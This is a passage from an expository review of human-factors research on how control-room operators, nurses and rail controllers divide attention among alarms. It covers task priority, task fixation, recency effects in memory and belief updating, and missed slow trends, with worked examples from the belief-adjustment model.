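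- Gutzwiller and colleagues gave people four tasks at once and found a small effect of priority on which they chose.

The pilots' result matters for alarms because a crew might turn to an important problem late, even if they give it plenty of time once they do. But Wickens and colleagues had only three studies, so they could identify the direction of priority's effect but not its size.

### Gutzwiller's four tasks

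The experiments with four tasks come closest to the situation of an operator facing several reports. Robert Gutzwiller began them as a doctoral student, and Gutzwiller, in *Switch choice in applied multi-task management*, describes three of them. They used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that imitates the workload of flying without requiring any knowledge of aircraft. Zabala (2020), in *Validating the STOM Model Using MATB II and Eye-tracking*, later repeated one of the experiments and describes the tasks in detail:

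- Tracking: use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target in the middle of a square.
- Monitoring: watch two lights and four moving scales, and click on any that go out of their normal state. Each fault disappears after ten seconds if nobody responds.
- Communications: listen to radio messages, ignore those for other aircraft, and set the radio and frequency when a message is for your own.
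- Fuel management: keep two tanks at the right level by turning pumps on and off, and find another route for the fuel when a pump fails.

Tracking never stopped, so it served as the ongoing task. At intervals the program produced events in two of the other tasks at almost the same time, and the researchers recorded which one the participant dealt with first. In Zabala's version, each of the three possible pairs occurred twice in a ten-minute trial. Participants could use only one hand, which kept them from doing two tasks at once.

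The researchers varied difficulty by making the circle move more and the joystick respond more slowly. They varied priority by telling one group that all four tasks mattered equally and another that tracking came first. Afterwards, participants compared the tasks in pairs and judged which was harder, more interesting and more important.

Across Gutzwiller's three experiments, participants chose a highly salient, easy task over one they rated as more interesting and more important. This is the clearest laboratory support for the idea that people can choose a vivid report over an important one, even when they know which matters more.

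The winning task was both salient and easy, however, so the result can't show how much its salience contributed. In a later summary, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues wrote that easier tasks were consistently more attractive and that salience and interest played a secondary role. If so, people chose the winning task mainly because it was easy. The four tasks also differed in ways the ratings did not cover, such as how long each took and what happened if a person ignored it.

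Reports of the effect of priority differ. Gutzwiller's dissertation reports that both difficulty and priority influenced switching. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2014), in *Workload overload modeling*, found that priority determined whether people spent longer on a task when it became harder. But Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016), in *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, reported no influence of priority in an experiment with the same four tasks. These findings are consistent if the priority instructions changed how much effort people put into tracking when it became demanding but had little effect on which task they picked. This explanation would also match what Raby and Wickens saw in pilots.

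### Later tests of priority

In 2017, Gutzwiller and Sitzman tried to make people more likely to choose tasks by priority. According to Zabala, they stressed priority heavily in the instructions and kept task difficulty constant. The instructions changed neither how often people switched tasks nor how long they spent on each one. Researchers have called this priority neglect.

Zabala's own experiment, which added an eye tracker, had a similar result. Participants who were told that tracking was the top priority rated it as more important than the other group did (5.5 points to 2.3). They had rated it lower than the other group before the instructions, so they had evidently taken the instructions in. Yet they switched to and from tracking about as often as the other group.

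Zabala had planned for 80 participants, but the COVID-19 pandemic cut recruitment short at 27. With so few people, a comparison between two groups could easily miss a moderate effect. The experiment also contradicted STOM on difficulty, since people switched to tracking more when it was hard (24 times a trial) than when it was easy (20 times). Zabala explains this using a theory by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines. A fast-changing task gets worse when a person leaves it, so it makes sense to go back often.

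Zabala analysed eye-tracking data for 1,122 events and found that people looked at the right part of the screen for 946 of them, or 84 per cent. Nearly all the missed events were in the monitoring task, where the lights and scales returned to normal after ten seconds. People who did not follow the priorities had therefore usually seen that something needed doing, although looking at an area does not prove that they understood the event. This suggests that brighter signals alone would not have changed their choices much.

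Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested STOM with more realistic work. More than 50 students, mostly in engineering, operated a simulated robotic arm on a spacecraft while managing its air supply. They trained for two hours and returned on another day for seven trials. A fault appeared in the air system in each trial. A decision aid told them how to diagnose and repair it in the first six trials but gave no help in the seventh. Participants had to stop the arm whenever they gave the air system more than a glance, so they had to choose between the two tasks.

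Participants spent more time on the air system when it had a fault, and more again when the aid failed. Among those whose arm ran on autopilot, attention to the air system during a fault rose from 73 to 83 per cent. STOM accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in attention across eight conditions, but only after the researchers changed its formula. They removed priority, which had worsened the predictions in some versions, and assumed that difficulty made a task more attractive rather than less, because the harder tasks had received more attention. The close fit is not surprising, since the researchers chose the formula to suit only eight data points.

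This experiment provides little evidence about whether people neglect important tasks. The researchers had told everyone that the arm and the air supply were equally important, so priority could have almost no effect on their choices. It is also not a mistake to give more time to a system that has broken down.

Wickens and colleagues offer a plausible reason why priority has had so little effect on which task people choose in these experiments. People experience a task's difficulty, interest and salience while doing it, but they are told its priority only once, before they start. In control rooms, by contrast, a colour or sound can show each alarm's priority when it arrives. In simulated alarm floods, operators have tended to deal with the high-priority alarms first.

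The experiments also leave out much of what makes an alarm urgent. In 2000 Michael Freed proposed that people choose between tasks by weighing how soon each must be done, how much it matters, how long it will take, and how disruptive it would be to interrupt the current one. Freed expected priority to have more influence during multiple failures or cascades of alarms, but nobody had formally validated the model by the time of the robotic-arm study. Gutzwiller's participants heard only that one task mattered more. Letting the circle drift put no aircraft in danger, and volunteers who chose the easy task lost only a few points of accuracy.

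Some people get better at setting priorities. Neth, Khemlani and colleagues (2006), in *Juggling multiple tasks*, studied people who managed several tasks in a computer simulation. Participants improved with practice as they became more sensitive to the properties of the tasks, and the stronger performers prioritised better. Because the study compared stronger and weaker performers, it does not show how the stronger ones would cope with a distracting signal. But it does suggest that instructions are a poor substitute for a beginner's own experience of what happens when a task goes undone.

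Researchers have not settled how overloaded people choose their next task. Wickens and Gutzwiller (2017), in *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)*, identified six uncertainties about how people choose to switch tasks. *Effects of Task Priority and Difficulty in Multitasking Across Screens* (*Human Factors*, July 2026) re-examines how priority and difficulty interact when people supervise several tasks on separate displays.

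### Task fixation

People sometimes stay with one task long after they should have left it, which researchers call task fixation or cognitive tunnelling. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria give the example of an airliner that crashed in the Florida Everglades after its pilots became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude. They also mention the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which operators busy diagnosing a fault missed a critical indicator.

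Fixation, a reluctance to switch from one problem to another, resembles the cognitive lockup that Moray and Rotenberg observed. It makes people less likely to turn to the newest report. This helps if the serious problem came first, because later reports are less likely to distract from it, but it can be dangerous if the first problem was minor, such as a burnt-out lamp, because the serious one has to wait. Fixation can therefore keep attention on a minor problem at the expense of a serious one, even after the minor problem is no longer vivid or recent.

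After the robotic-arm experiment, Wickens and colleagues proposed that people pick the easier of two waiting tasks but are less willing to leave a hard task once they have begun it. A person in the middle of a difficult diagnosis has several readings and half-tested ideas in mind and would have to rebuild them after an interruption. They may also feel that they have put too much effort into it to stop.

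Zabala's data do not fit this idea very well. People looked at the tracking task for longer in total when it was hard, about 263 seconds a trial compared with 217. But dividing the looking time by the number of switches to the task gives roughly 11 seconds in both cases, so people seem to have returned to the hard task more often without staying longer each time. This calculation is rough because Zabala counted switches from people's responses but measured looking time from their eyes.

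How long a person has spent on a task may also matter. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2016), in *The role of time on task in multi-task management*, tested a theory that people become less resistant to switching the longer they work on a task. Gutzwiller's dissertation reports that a task is easier to interrupt at some moments than at others, depending partly on the mental work it requires and which task is competing with it.

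In another of the dissertation's experiments, a task became less rewarding the longer people did it, and they became more likely to leave it. *The role of reward and effort over time in task switching* (Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg, 2018) describes this in terms of a rate of return, the reward from a task divided by the effort it takes. On that account, an operator who is making no progress on a fault should eventually give up and look at something else. Fixation would be most likely when the operator keeps believing, rightly or wrongly, that the answer is close. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria suggested that people might stay because they are almost finished, but they had no data on it.

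### Nurses in a Dutch neonatal unit

Most participants in these experiments had only just learned their tasks, whereas nurses know their patients and have seen what follows from thousands of alarms. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied how nurses used that knowledge in a neonatal intensive care unit at Máxima Medical Centre in the Netherlands. Each infant had a private room, so the nurses often could not see the patient when an alarm went off. Every critical alarm also went to a handheld device they carried.

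The researchers fixed a small camera above the monitor in each of ten infants' rooms, facing the door, and took a picture every five seconds. Over 2,369 hours the infants' equipment produced 5,967 critical alarms, and the cameras covered 5,451 of them. For a typical infant, a nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. Around 3,400 alarms sounded with no nurse in the room. Nurses entered within 90 seconds for 26 per cent of these, and when they did, they took a median of 55 seconds.

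Most of the alarms were very short, so a response rate of 26 per cent does not necessarily indicate neglect. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, and a nurse who set off at once would often have arrived after the infant had recovered. Which alarms brought a nurse to the room is more useful to know than the overall rate. The table gives the three most common types, with the odds of a response relative to a low-oxygen alarm.

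| Type of critical alarm | Number with no nurse in the room | Median duration | Odds of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 1,978 | 10 seconds | 1 |
| Slow heart rate | 887 | 6 seconds | 1.47 |
| Ventilator | 397 | 9 seconds | 0.35 |

By these odds, if nurses responded to 26 per cent of low-oxygen alarms, they would respond to about 34 per cent of otherwise similar slow-heart-rate alarms and 11 per cent of ventilator alarms. Each additional 20 seconds of alarm raised the odds of a response by 15 per cent.

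The infant's condition mattered too. Differences between infants that the other measurements did not explain accounted for 30 per cent of the variance in the nurses' responses. The odds tended to be lower for infants with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often dipped, and higher for those with acute problems such as a serious infection or bleeding in the brain. One infant with chronic lung disease had odds 0.08 times the average, and one with an infection had odds 3.25 times the average.

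The number of alarms does not seem to explain the pattern by itself. The infant with the very low odds had the most alarms, 1,573, so the nurses might have grown tired of the infants whose alarms went off most. But the infant with the second-highest number, 1,284, had higher odds than average, and an infant with only 75 had lower odds than average. Ten infants are too few to rule fatigue out.

All these alarms had the same top rank and reached the same handheld devices, so the nurses must have been using something besides the designers' priority to tell them apart. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that they used the infant's history and other information. They said that they looked at the handheld device immediately and then took these into account. Only 23 per cent said that they went straight to the room. Of the unit's 62 nurses, 56 completed the questionnaire, and three quarters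 of those had more than ten years' experience in neonatal intensive care.

This is good evidence that experienced nurses respond to meaning, but weaker evidence that they respond to meaning instead of salience, because Joshi and colleagues did not measure how noticeable each alarm was. A longer alarm is more likely to signal a real problem, but it also gives a busy nurse more time to notice it. The cameras recorded who came through the door but not what the nurse had been doing, so they can't show whether a nurse chose one infant's alarm over another's. The nurses said they responded more slowly while caring for another patient or preparing medicines, which fits STOM's assumption that people prefer to continue the task they are already doing.

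The study also does not show that the nurses' choices were safe, because Joshi and colleagues did not check what happened to infants after each unanswered alarm. They cite research linking episodes of low oxygen lasting over a minute with death and disability in very premature infants. The monitor waited ten seconds before sounding a low-oxygen alarm, and the nurse typically took nearly another minute to arrive, so waiting to see whether an alarm would clear could use up most of the available time.

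### Rail power controllers and Duncan's operator

Railway electricity controllers face a similar choice, but their decisions affect trains and track workers rather than patients. For *Alarm handling for health monitoring* (2016), Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues observed six of these controllers, half the staff of a London control room, for a total of 18 hours. The controllers watch for power loss and switch off sections of track so that maintenance teams can work on them. A banner on their screen shows up to seven unaccepted alarms, each with a priority from one to six.

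The researchers filmed the controllers from when an alarm sounded until they cleared it, noted what they used in each 15-second period, and questioned them afterwards. When several alarms came together, the controllers decided what order to handle them in, mainly to keep people safe and reduce train delays. They judged the likely effect of each alarm from its type and the location of the equipment. To help decide how serious a new alarm was, they also compared it with similar cases they remembered.

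Controllers' knowledge could also mislead them. Of the 22 alarm episodes that Dadashi and colleagues recorded, 11 were expected, usually because maintenance was under way. Controllers mostly handled these by phoning the team on the track to check. They said they sometimes attributed an unexpected alarm to maintenance in the same area, and that this could have led to serious problems if they had not caught the error quickly. This mistake comes from a reasonable but wrong interpretation of the alarm, rather than from how bright or recent it is.

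The study shows how experienced controllers approach alarms when they have time to think. They had 22 alarms in 18 hours, or about one every 49 minutes, which is nowhere near an alarm flood. The researchers also showed them a list of possible strategies, including queuing, and asked which they had used. People are not always right about why they did something, and a list makes it easy to choose a respectable answer. To check whether the controllers really prioritised by safety, a study would have to compare the order in which they dealt with simultaneous alarms with an independent ranking of the danger.

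In 1972 the psychologist Keith Duncan found that a skilled operator used at most four of seven simultaneous alarms. An experienced operator may need only a few because alarms often share a cause. For instance, when a pump stops, the resulting low flow, low pressure and high temperature can each set off an alarm, and the operator may recognise the fault before reading them all.

Duncan's finding that operators can ignore several signals and still reach the right diagnosis makes unread signals less worrying, but it does not show that operators ignore the right ones. The alarms that best identify a fault are not necessarily those that warn of the most harm. An operator who finds the cause of one of four alarms may assume that it also explains the other three. If one of those comes from a separate and more dangerous fault, the operator could miss it because they are skilled at recognising the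 first.

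## How the timing of a report changes the attention and weight it gets

Suppose a pump alarm arrives five minutes after a tank alarm, while a controller is still looking into the tank's rising level. The pump may get more attention than the tank for four separate reasons, all called recency. The pump alarm is still flashing. Its line is at the top of the alarm list, while the tank's line may have scrolled out of sight. Once the controller turns to the pump, they start to forget their plan for the tank. And if both alarms bear on the same question, such as whether a cooling circuit is leaking, the controller may give the later one too much weight.

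Each effect needs its own remedy. Re-sorting the list would keep the tank alarm in view, but it wouldn't help a controller who had misjudged what the two alarms meant together.

### New signals and new lines

The flashing pump alarm draws attention because of its sudden onset, an effect shown in laboratory experiments. This is a form of salience and has little to do with the age of the report. If the older tank alarm began to flash again, it would draw attention just as strongly, and a new alarm that appeared without a sound or flash would draw much less.

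Once a newest-first alarm list fills the page, each new alarm pushes the oldest one onto the next page, whatever its priority. To see it again, the operator has to scroll or change pages, which takes time and attention away from the process displays. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* points out that the operator also won't notice if an alarm from early in a flood clears by itself on a later page.

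How long a line stays visible depends on the alarm rate. Suppose a page holds 30 lines and every alarm activation adds a new one. At the target rate of one alarm every ten minutes, a line stays on the page for five hours. At 110 alarms in ten minutes, it stays for less than three minutes, and at 316, it stays for less than a minute.

Those two rates come from a trial that the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, ran in 2007 and 2008. Forty-five working console operators from Sasol's synthetic-fuel plants at Secunda in South Africa each faced six simulated floods. They had to identify the equipment in trouble, the key alarms and the underlying fault. The floods averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, and the busiest had 316 alarms in total. A typical flood had only about 30 distinct alarms, so most of the scrolling came from repeats.

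The operators used either an ordinary alarm list or one of two displays with an overview of the plant above the list. All three let them limit the list to one area of the plant, and those who did so tended to respond better. The researchers had taught everyone this method, but many operators went back to reading the full list, as they did at work. Some thought they had done better that way, apparently because they noticed fewer alarms and so didn't know what they had missed.

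Unlike other experiments, the trial did not compare a newest-first list with the same list in another order, so it can't show how many serious alarms operators miss because of scrolling alone. But scrolling does hide older alarms, and it hides them fastest when operators have the least time to look for them.

### Memory for interrupted tasks

A controller who leaves the tank to deal with the pump has to remember to come back. Psychologists often modelled this kind of memory as a stack, like a pile of trays. A new goal goes on top, and when the person finishes it, the previous goal is still there, unchanged. If memory worked like that, an interruption would take up time but have no other effect.

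Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that people store goals in ordinary memory and forget them as they forget other things. In their model, each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does. They calculate activation as

m = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and T is the time since they formed it. The model allows about one retrieval every tenth of a second. A controller who concentrates on the plan to check the tank for two seconds retrieves it about 20 times, which gives an activation of ln(20/√2), or 2.65. The numbers have no natural unit and matter only in comparison with those of other goals.

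Suppose the controller then gives the pump the same two seconds of thought and does not think about the tank again. The activation of the tank plan falls by 1.70 in the first minute after the controller forms it, to 0.95, and by only 1.15 over the next nine minutes, to −0.20. The goal of fixing the pump starts at 2.65 and fades more slowly, because the controller keeps using it. This may help explain how people can be reluctant to leave an ongoing task yet lose track of it once they do.

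Activation also fluctuates at random, so the older goal will occasionally become the more active one by chance. Otherwise, Altmann and Trafton think a suspended goal can return only with a cue, something in the surroundings or in the person's thoughts that raises the goal's activation. The person must have attended to the cue before leaving the task, so that memory links it with the goal, and must come across it again later. The cue works best if it is linked to few other goals.

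By this reasoning, an alarm tile for the tank would be a good reminder because it stays in the same place, the controller saw it when the problem began, and it refers to one condition. A line that has scrolled off the alarm list can't serve as a reminder. A general "alarms outstanding" light would be visible but would refer to every unfinished job at once.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, players must set that goal aside and clear the other disks out of the way. They may leave a goal for five to ten seconds while they work on something else. The researchers built a computer simulation of this process and used it to account for the times and errors of people who had done the puzzle.

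Studies of interruption are closer to the controller's problem. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, interrupted people partway through a similar puzzle. People took longer to resume a goal the longer it had been suspended, and longer after a complex interruption than after a simple one. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found the same two effects in three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute. The effect of length also depended on how demanding the interruption was, as one would expect if an easy interruption lets people rehearse what they were doing.

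Researchers have long disagreed about whether people forget because time passes or because newer material interferes with older material. Altmann and Schunn (2002), in *Integrating Decay and Interference*, argue that both processes must contribute. If they are right, an alarm flood would strain memory in two ways, because each new alarm takes up time and gives the operator another goal to confuse with the old ones.

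These experiments measured how slowly people resumed a task they knew was waiting on the screen, but not how often people forget to return when nothing prompts them, which is the greater danger in a control room. The interruptions were also short compared with the time needed to repair a pump. It is well established that people are slower to resume a task after an interruption. It is reasonable to extrapolate that operators also forget some alarms entirely, but nothing in the model suggests they would forget trivial alarms more readily than serious ones.

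### The belief-adjustment model

Even an operator who remembers both reports may combine them badly. The best-known theory of how order affects such judgements is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in full in 1992. They proposed that people hold a current belief, the anchor, and adjust it as each new item of evidence arrives. Ibrahim and Shehata explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (1993) that the size of the adjustment depends on the anchor. Negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive evidence raises a strong belief less.

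Let S be the current belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and let s be the strength of the new item, ignoring its sign. In the simplest version of the model:

- After positive evidence, the new belief is S + s(1 − S). The item closes a share s of the gap between the current belief and certainty.
- After negative evidence, the new belief is S − sS. The item removes a share s of the current belief.

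The full model also multiplies each adjustment by the person's sensitivity to that kind of evidence, which is 1 for both kinds here.

Suppose the controller thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the cooling circuit is leaking. A low-pressure alarm supports a leak with a strength of +0.6, and a normal flow reading counts against it with a strength of −0.6.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
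|---|---|---|
| Alarm, then normal reading | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Normal reading, then alarm | 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 |

The controller has the same two facts in both cases but ends up thinking a leak is unlikely in one and likely in the other, depending on which fact arrived last. The first fact moves the belief by 0.3, which leaves more room for the second to move it back, so the second moves it by 0.48.

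Under the rules of probability, the order of the two reports should not change the controller's final belief that there is a leak. An alarm that is four times as likely with a leak as without one should raise that belief from 0.5 to 0.8. A normal reading that is four times as likely without a leak as with one, and independent of the alarm, should bring it back to 0.5.

In this version of the model, the gap between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting belief, so here it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two weak items with strengths of 0.2 would give a gap of only 0.04, so a recency effect should be large only when strong reports conflict. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) similarly reports larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value.

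When all the evidence supports the same conclusion, its order should not matter. Positive items with strengths of 0.6 and 0.3, in either order, leave 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 of the original gap between the belief and 1, so a belief of 0.5 rises to 0.86. Many alarms in a flood support the same conclusion because they all follow from the same fault.

The calculation assumes that people revise their belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected different results when people judge only at the end, and in some of those cases they expected early information to get extra weight (primacy). Their predictions also depend on the number and complexity of the items. Nobody asks an operator for a probability after each alarm, so it isn't obvious which version of the model applies in a control room.

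### Who shows recency, and for how long

In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000), 140 students played the commander of a warship who must decide whether an approaching aircraft is friendly. They learned whether the aircraft was on a commercial air route and whether it had answered a radio warning. They rated their belief that it was friendly, from 0 to 100, before any evidence and after each item. When the two items conflicted, the average final rating was 50.8 if the item suggesting it was friendly came last and 41.9 if that item came first.

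That is a clear recency effect, but at 9 points it is far smaller than the 36 points in the worked example. The students practiced in blocks of 36 trials in which they could learn the aircraft's true identity. The effect remained after one block of practice but was gone after three.

Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, had earlier found recency in the ratings of 40 students, even though they had done 50 practice trials of the same kind and learned most of the relevant frequencies. The two results are compatible if people need about a hundred cases to overcome the effect. Instruction may be less useful than practice, since the 1993 experiments found recency even after training meant to help people understand the task. Operators may not get enough practice with serious alarms. An operator may see a hundred minor pump faults in a career,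 but probably not a hundred serious leaks, and will often not find out whether an early judgement was right.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, gave people four signals, one after another, about which of two states was true and asked for a probability after each. Only a quarter to a third of them showed any order effect, but for that minority it was large. When three signals pointed one way and one pointed the other, their final belief was 25 to 57 percentage points lower if the odd signal came last. Many of them ended up favouring the state that the evidence made less likely.

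The overreaction did not last. If another signal followed the odd one, these people's judgments ended up about the same as if the odd one had come earlier. An operator who reacts this way might dismiss a leak because of one normal reading, then correct the mistake at the next abnormal one. The harm would depend on how soon the next reading came and whether the operator was still looking.

### The Patriot studies

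Most people in these experiments were novices, and the evidence was abstract. The main tests with experts used officers who operate Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system. As information about an aircraft on their radar comes in, these officers decide whether it is friendly or hostile and whether to engage it.

Adelman and Bresnick (1995) describe an experiment with Patriot officers on the training simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the order of the information changed the officers' numerical estimates, how they identified the same aircraft, and what action they took against it. The results fitted Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions, and the early Patriot studies generally counted as support for recency.

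In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues continued to test the model. But in another simulator study, published in 1996, the group found primacy, the opposite of what the model had predicted. The officers gave more weight to their first information about an aircraft than to what came later.

Adelman's explanation, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, is that experts interpret each new item in the light of what they already know. Suppose an aircraft leaves a corridor reserved for friendly traffic. An officer who already thinks it friendly may suppose that the pilot is avoiding bad weather, and so give the departure little weight and keep the first impression. If no innocent explanation comes to mind, the departure counts heavily against the aircraft and outweighs what came before. Adelman therefore expects primacy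 when people can explain the latest item away and recency when they can't.

The belief-adjustment model can't explain this, because it gives each item a fixed strength before the person sees it, whereas in Adelman's account the strength depends on what came first. Adelman found the same reinterpretation in teams of two as in individuals, so a second person may share the mistake instead of correcting it.

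This explanation could fit any result if researchers decide that an item was easy to explain away only after they have found primacy, and in that case they haven't tested it. The group's 1998 follow-up study found primacy when the officers could reinterpret the later information. This supports the explanation, but the study comes from the group that proposed it.

Adelman's account also matches what the London rail power controllers said about sometimes attributing an unexpected alarm to nearby maintenance. Because they had a ready explanation, the new alarm seemed less significant to them. In such cases the newest report may be the serious one, and the operator may give it too little weight.

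### The Work Hazard Game

People who watch for danger are usually doing something else as well. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed the Work Hazard Game, with coal miners in mind, to test whether the order of warnings matters more in that situation. Players earned 10 points each time they completed a simple pattern on a grid. Warnings appeared one by one around the edge of the grid, each marked with a percentage from 0 to 10. The percentages added up to the chance that an emergency would begin in that round. During an emergency, players lost 15 points each turn, but they did not find out that one had started until they stopped. Each round lasted five turns, and players could stop only at the start of a round.

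Eighteen people played three versions. The versions differed only in the order of the warnings within a round, and the total risk was the same in all three whenever players could stop. On average, players worked for 55.8 turns when the larger warning came last, 61.9 when the two warnings were equal, and 63.9 when the smaller one came last.

These averages suggest recency, but the overall comparison had a p-value of .09. If order made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 9 per cent of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. Two of the 18 players had stopped before there was any risk, so they may have misunderstood the game. When the researchers left them out, the p-value rose to .31.

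The second study had 43 players and a harder memory test. Each warning disappeared after one turn, and players had to reproduce a sequence of either three or five squares. With five squares, they worked for an average of 20.0 turns when the larger warning came last and 23.9 when the smaller one did (p = .08). With three squares, the averages were nearly the same, at 23.9 and 24.6. However, the effect was not significantly larger in the harder task (p = .11), so the study does not establish that mental load causes recency.

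Even a firm result would not have supported the version of the belief-adjustment model described above. No warning ever lowered the risk, so all the evidence was consistent, and the model predicts that order makes no difference in that case. The players also don't seem to have taken a small final warning as a sign of safety. In the second study, they worked longer when the smaller warnings came last, but they also thought it more likely that they had stopped during an emergency. The researchers suggested that players may have reacted to how uneasy the last warning made them feel, without changing their estimate of the risk.

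The evidence that operators give a report more weight because it is later is therefore weak. Novices do this when strong items conflict, but many people don't, practice can remove the effect, and experts sometimes give more weight to the earlier item. There is much stronger evidence that a new signal attracts attention, that a newest-first list hides older alarms during an alarm flood, and that people are slower to resume a task the longer they have been away from it. An operator who neglects the tank to deal with the pump is more likely to have lost sight or track of the tank than to have weighed the two reports and overrated the later one.

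## Why slow trends lose to small sudden events

In the last example, the controller's tank had at least set off an alarm before the pump did. Many dangerous trends have not yet crossed a setpoint, so the operator has no report to weigh against newer ones. The operator can find these trends only by looking at the readings.

### Seventy minutes without an alarm

Suppose the liquid level in a vessel is at 50 per cent and begins to rise by half a percentage point a minute. The high-level alarm sounds at 85 per cent, and the vessel overflows at 95. The level takes 70 minutes to reach the alarm, more than three quarters of the time before overflow, which leaves 20 minutes to find the cause and stop the rise.

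If other alarms arrive at two every ten minutes, the operator receives 14 during those 70 minutes. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives higher actual averages, of five to nine alarms every ten minutes in various industries. At nine, the operator would receive 63 alarms before the one for the vessel.

The vessel's level gives the operator little to notice. If the screen shows it as a bar 200 pixels high, the top moves one pixel a minute. Nothing appears, brightens or visibly moves, so in the SEEV model the vessel has almost no salience. An operator who glances at it every five minutes reads 50 per cent, then 52.5, then 55, all normal levels. If the vessel is on a page that nobody has opened, the operator doesn't see the level at all.

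Automatic control can hide a trend completely. If a vessel has a slow leak, the controller may open the inlet valve a little further to keep the level steady. The reading stays normal until the valve is fully open, and then it falls. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) say in *Problem detection* that a slow problem can turn into an emergency without warning if an automated system picks up the early signs and doesn't announce them.

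### Experiments on gradual change

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested whether people can miss a large change that happens in full view with nothing to distract them. They asked people to find the one thing that changed in each of about 60 photographs. In one experiment an object appeared or disappeared, and in another something changed colour.

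Some participants watched the change happen gradually over 12 seconds. Others saw the original photograph for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered photograph. A separate group of nine people saw the same changes happen instantly. Other people saw only one version of each photograph and guessed what the researchers would change.

| How the change happened | Object changes found | Colour changes found |
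|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| During a brief blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Not shown (guesses only) | 16% | 20% |

Some of the correct answers in the gradual condition were probably guesses. If participants who saw no change guessed as well as the guessing group, then participants saw about 57 per cent of the gradual object changes and 14 per cent of the gradual colour changes. The size of the changed area made no measurable difference.

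These people had no other task and knew that something was changing. They could see each change if they happened to be attending to the right place. They missed changes because nothing drew their attention there.

In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice when a picture no longer matches their memory of it, using videos in which a large central area slowly changed colour over 16 seconds. People who missed the change had a detailed memory of the last few moments, which faded quickly, and a longer-lasting memory that was too coarse for them to tell the stages of the change apart. Similarly, an operator might remember that the vessel was about half full, which is still roughly true at 55 per cent. The analogy is imperfect because a vessel's level is usually also shown as a number, which the operator can write down.

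Frey and colleagues' videos also contained quick, easily noticed changes, so they are relevant to the displacement claim. In the group's earlier work, the number of quick changes had no effect on how well people detected the slow one, and people did about as well when there were none. They missed the slow change because it was slow, whether or not quick changes competed with it.

That result counts against the simplest version of displacement, in which a sudden event makes people miss a trend just by attracting their attention. It doesn't rule out that a sudden event could displace a trend by giving people work to do. Viewers had nothing to fix after a quick change in a video, whereas an alarm can occupy an operator for ten minutes. The experiments also lasted only seconds, and nobody had to open another page to see the change.

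### How people first notice a problem

In 1986, Cowan proposed that people notice a problem once the differences between what they observe and what they want accumulate past a threshold. On that account, the rising vessel should eventually attract attention by itself, because every extra half-point brings the operator nearer the threshold.

Klein and colleagues dispute this. They reviewed a collection of more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interviews with people such as nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers and firefighters, and added eight new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. They argue that a reading can't add to a person's doubts until that person sees it as a sign of trouble, which depends on what they expect and think is happening. Noticing the sign and changing one's view of the situation may be the same mental act.

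The main example comes from a neonatal unit. A baby's temperature had dropped over four readings. The trainee nurse responsible for the baby noticed and turned up the heat in the incubator. An experienced nurse walking past saw that the baby's skin was mottled and its colour was off, then checked the chart and found that a small puncture from a blood test was still bleeding after several minutes. The experienced nurse fetched a doctor, who immediately put the baby on antibiotics. The baby was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

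The trainee saw the temperature readings and responded to them, apparently undistracted by anything vivid. But the trainee thought the falling temperature meant that the baby was cold, while the experienced nurse took it as a sign of illness. A brighter or louder temperature display would probably not have helped.

In another case from the same collection, a nurse did catch a slow trend. The nurse noticed fine tremors on one side of a very premature baby and suspected seizures, but the doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors seemed stronger and more frequent, and the baby's oxygen dropped with each one. By the third night the nurse had persuaded a doctor to order tests, which showed severe bleeding, and the baby recovered.

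Experience can also make a trend harder to see, because skilled people, like the Patriot officers, can explain away small deviations. Klein and colleagues suspect that each deviation people explain away makes them more committed to their original view, until some evidence makes them drop it all at once. If so, a growing trend might get harder to notice for a while. The researchers cite earlier studies of industrial control rooms in which newcomers often diagnosed a problem that the original crew had explained away.

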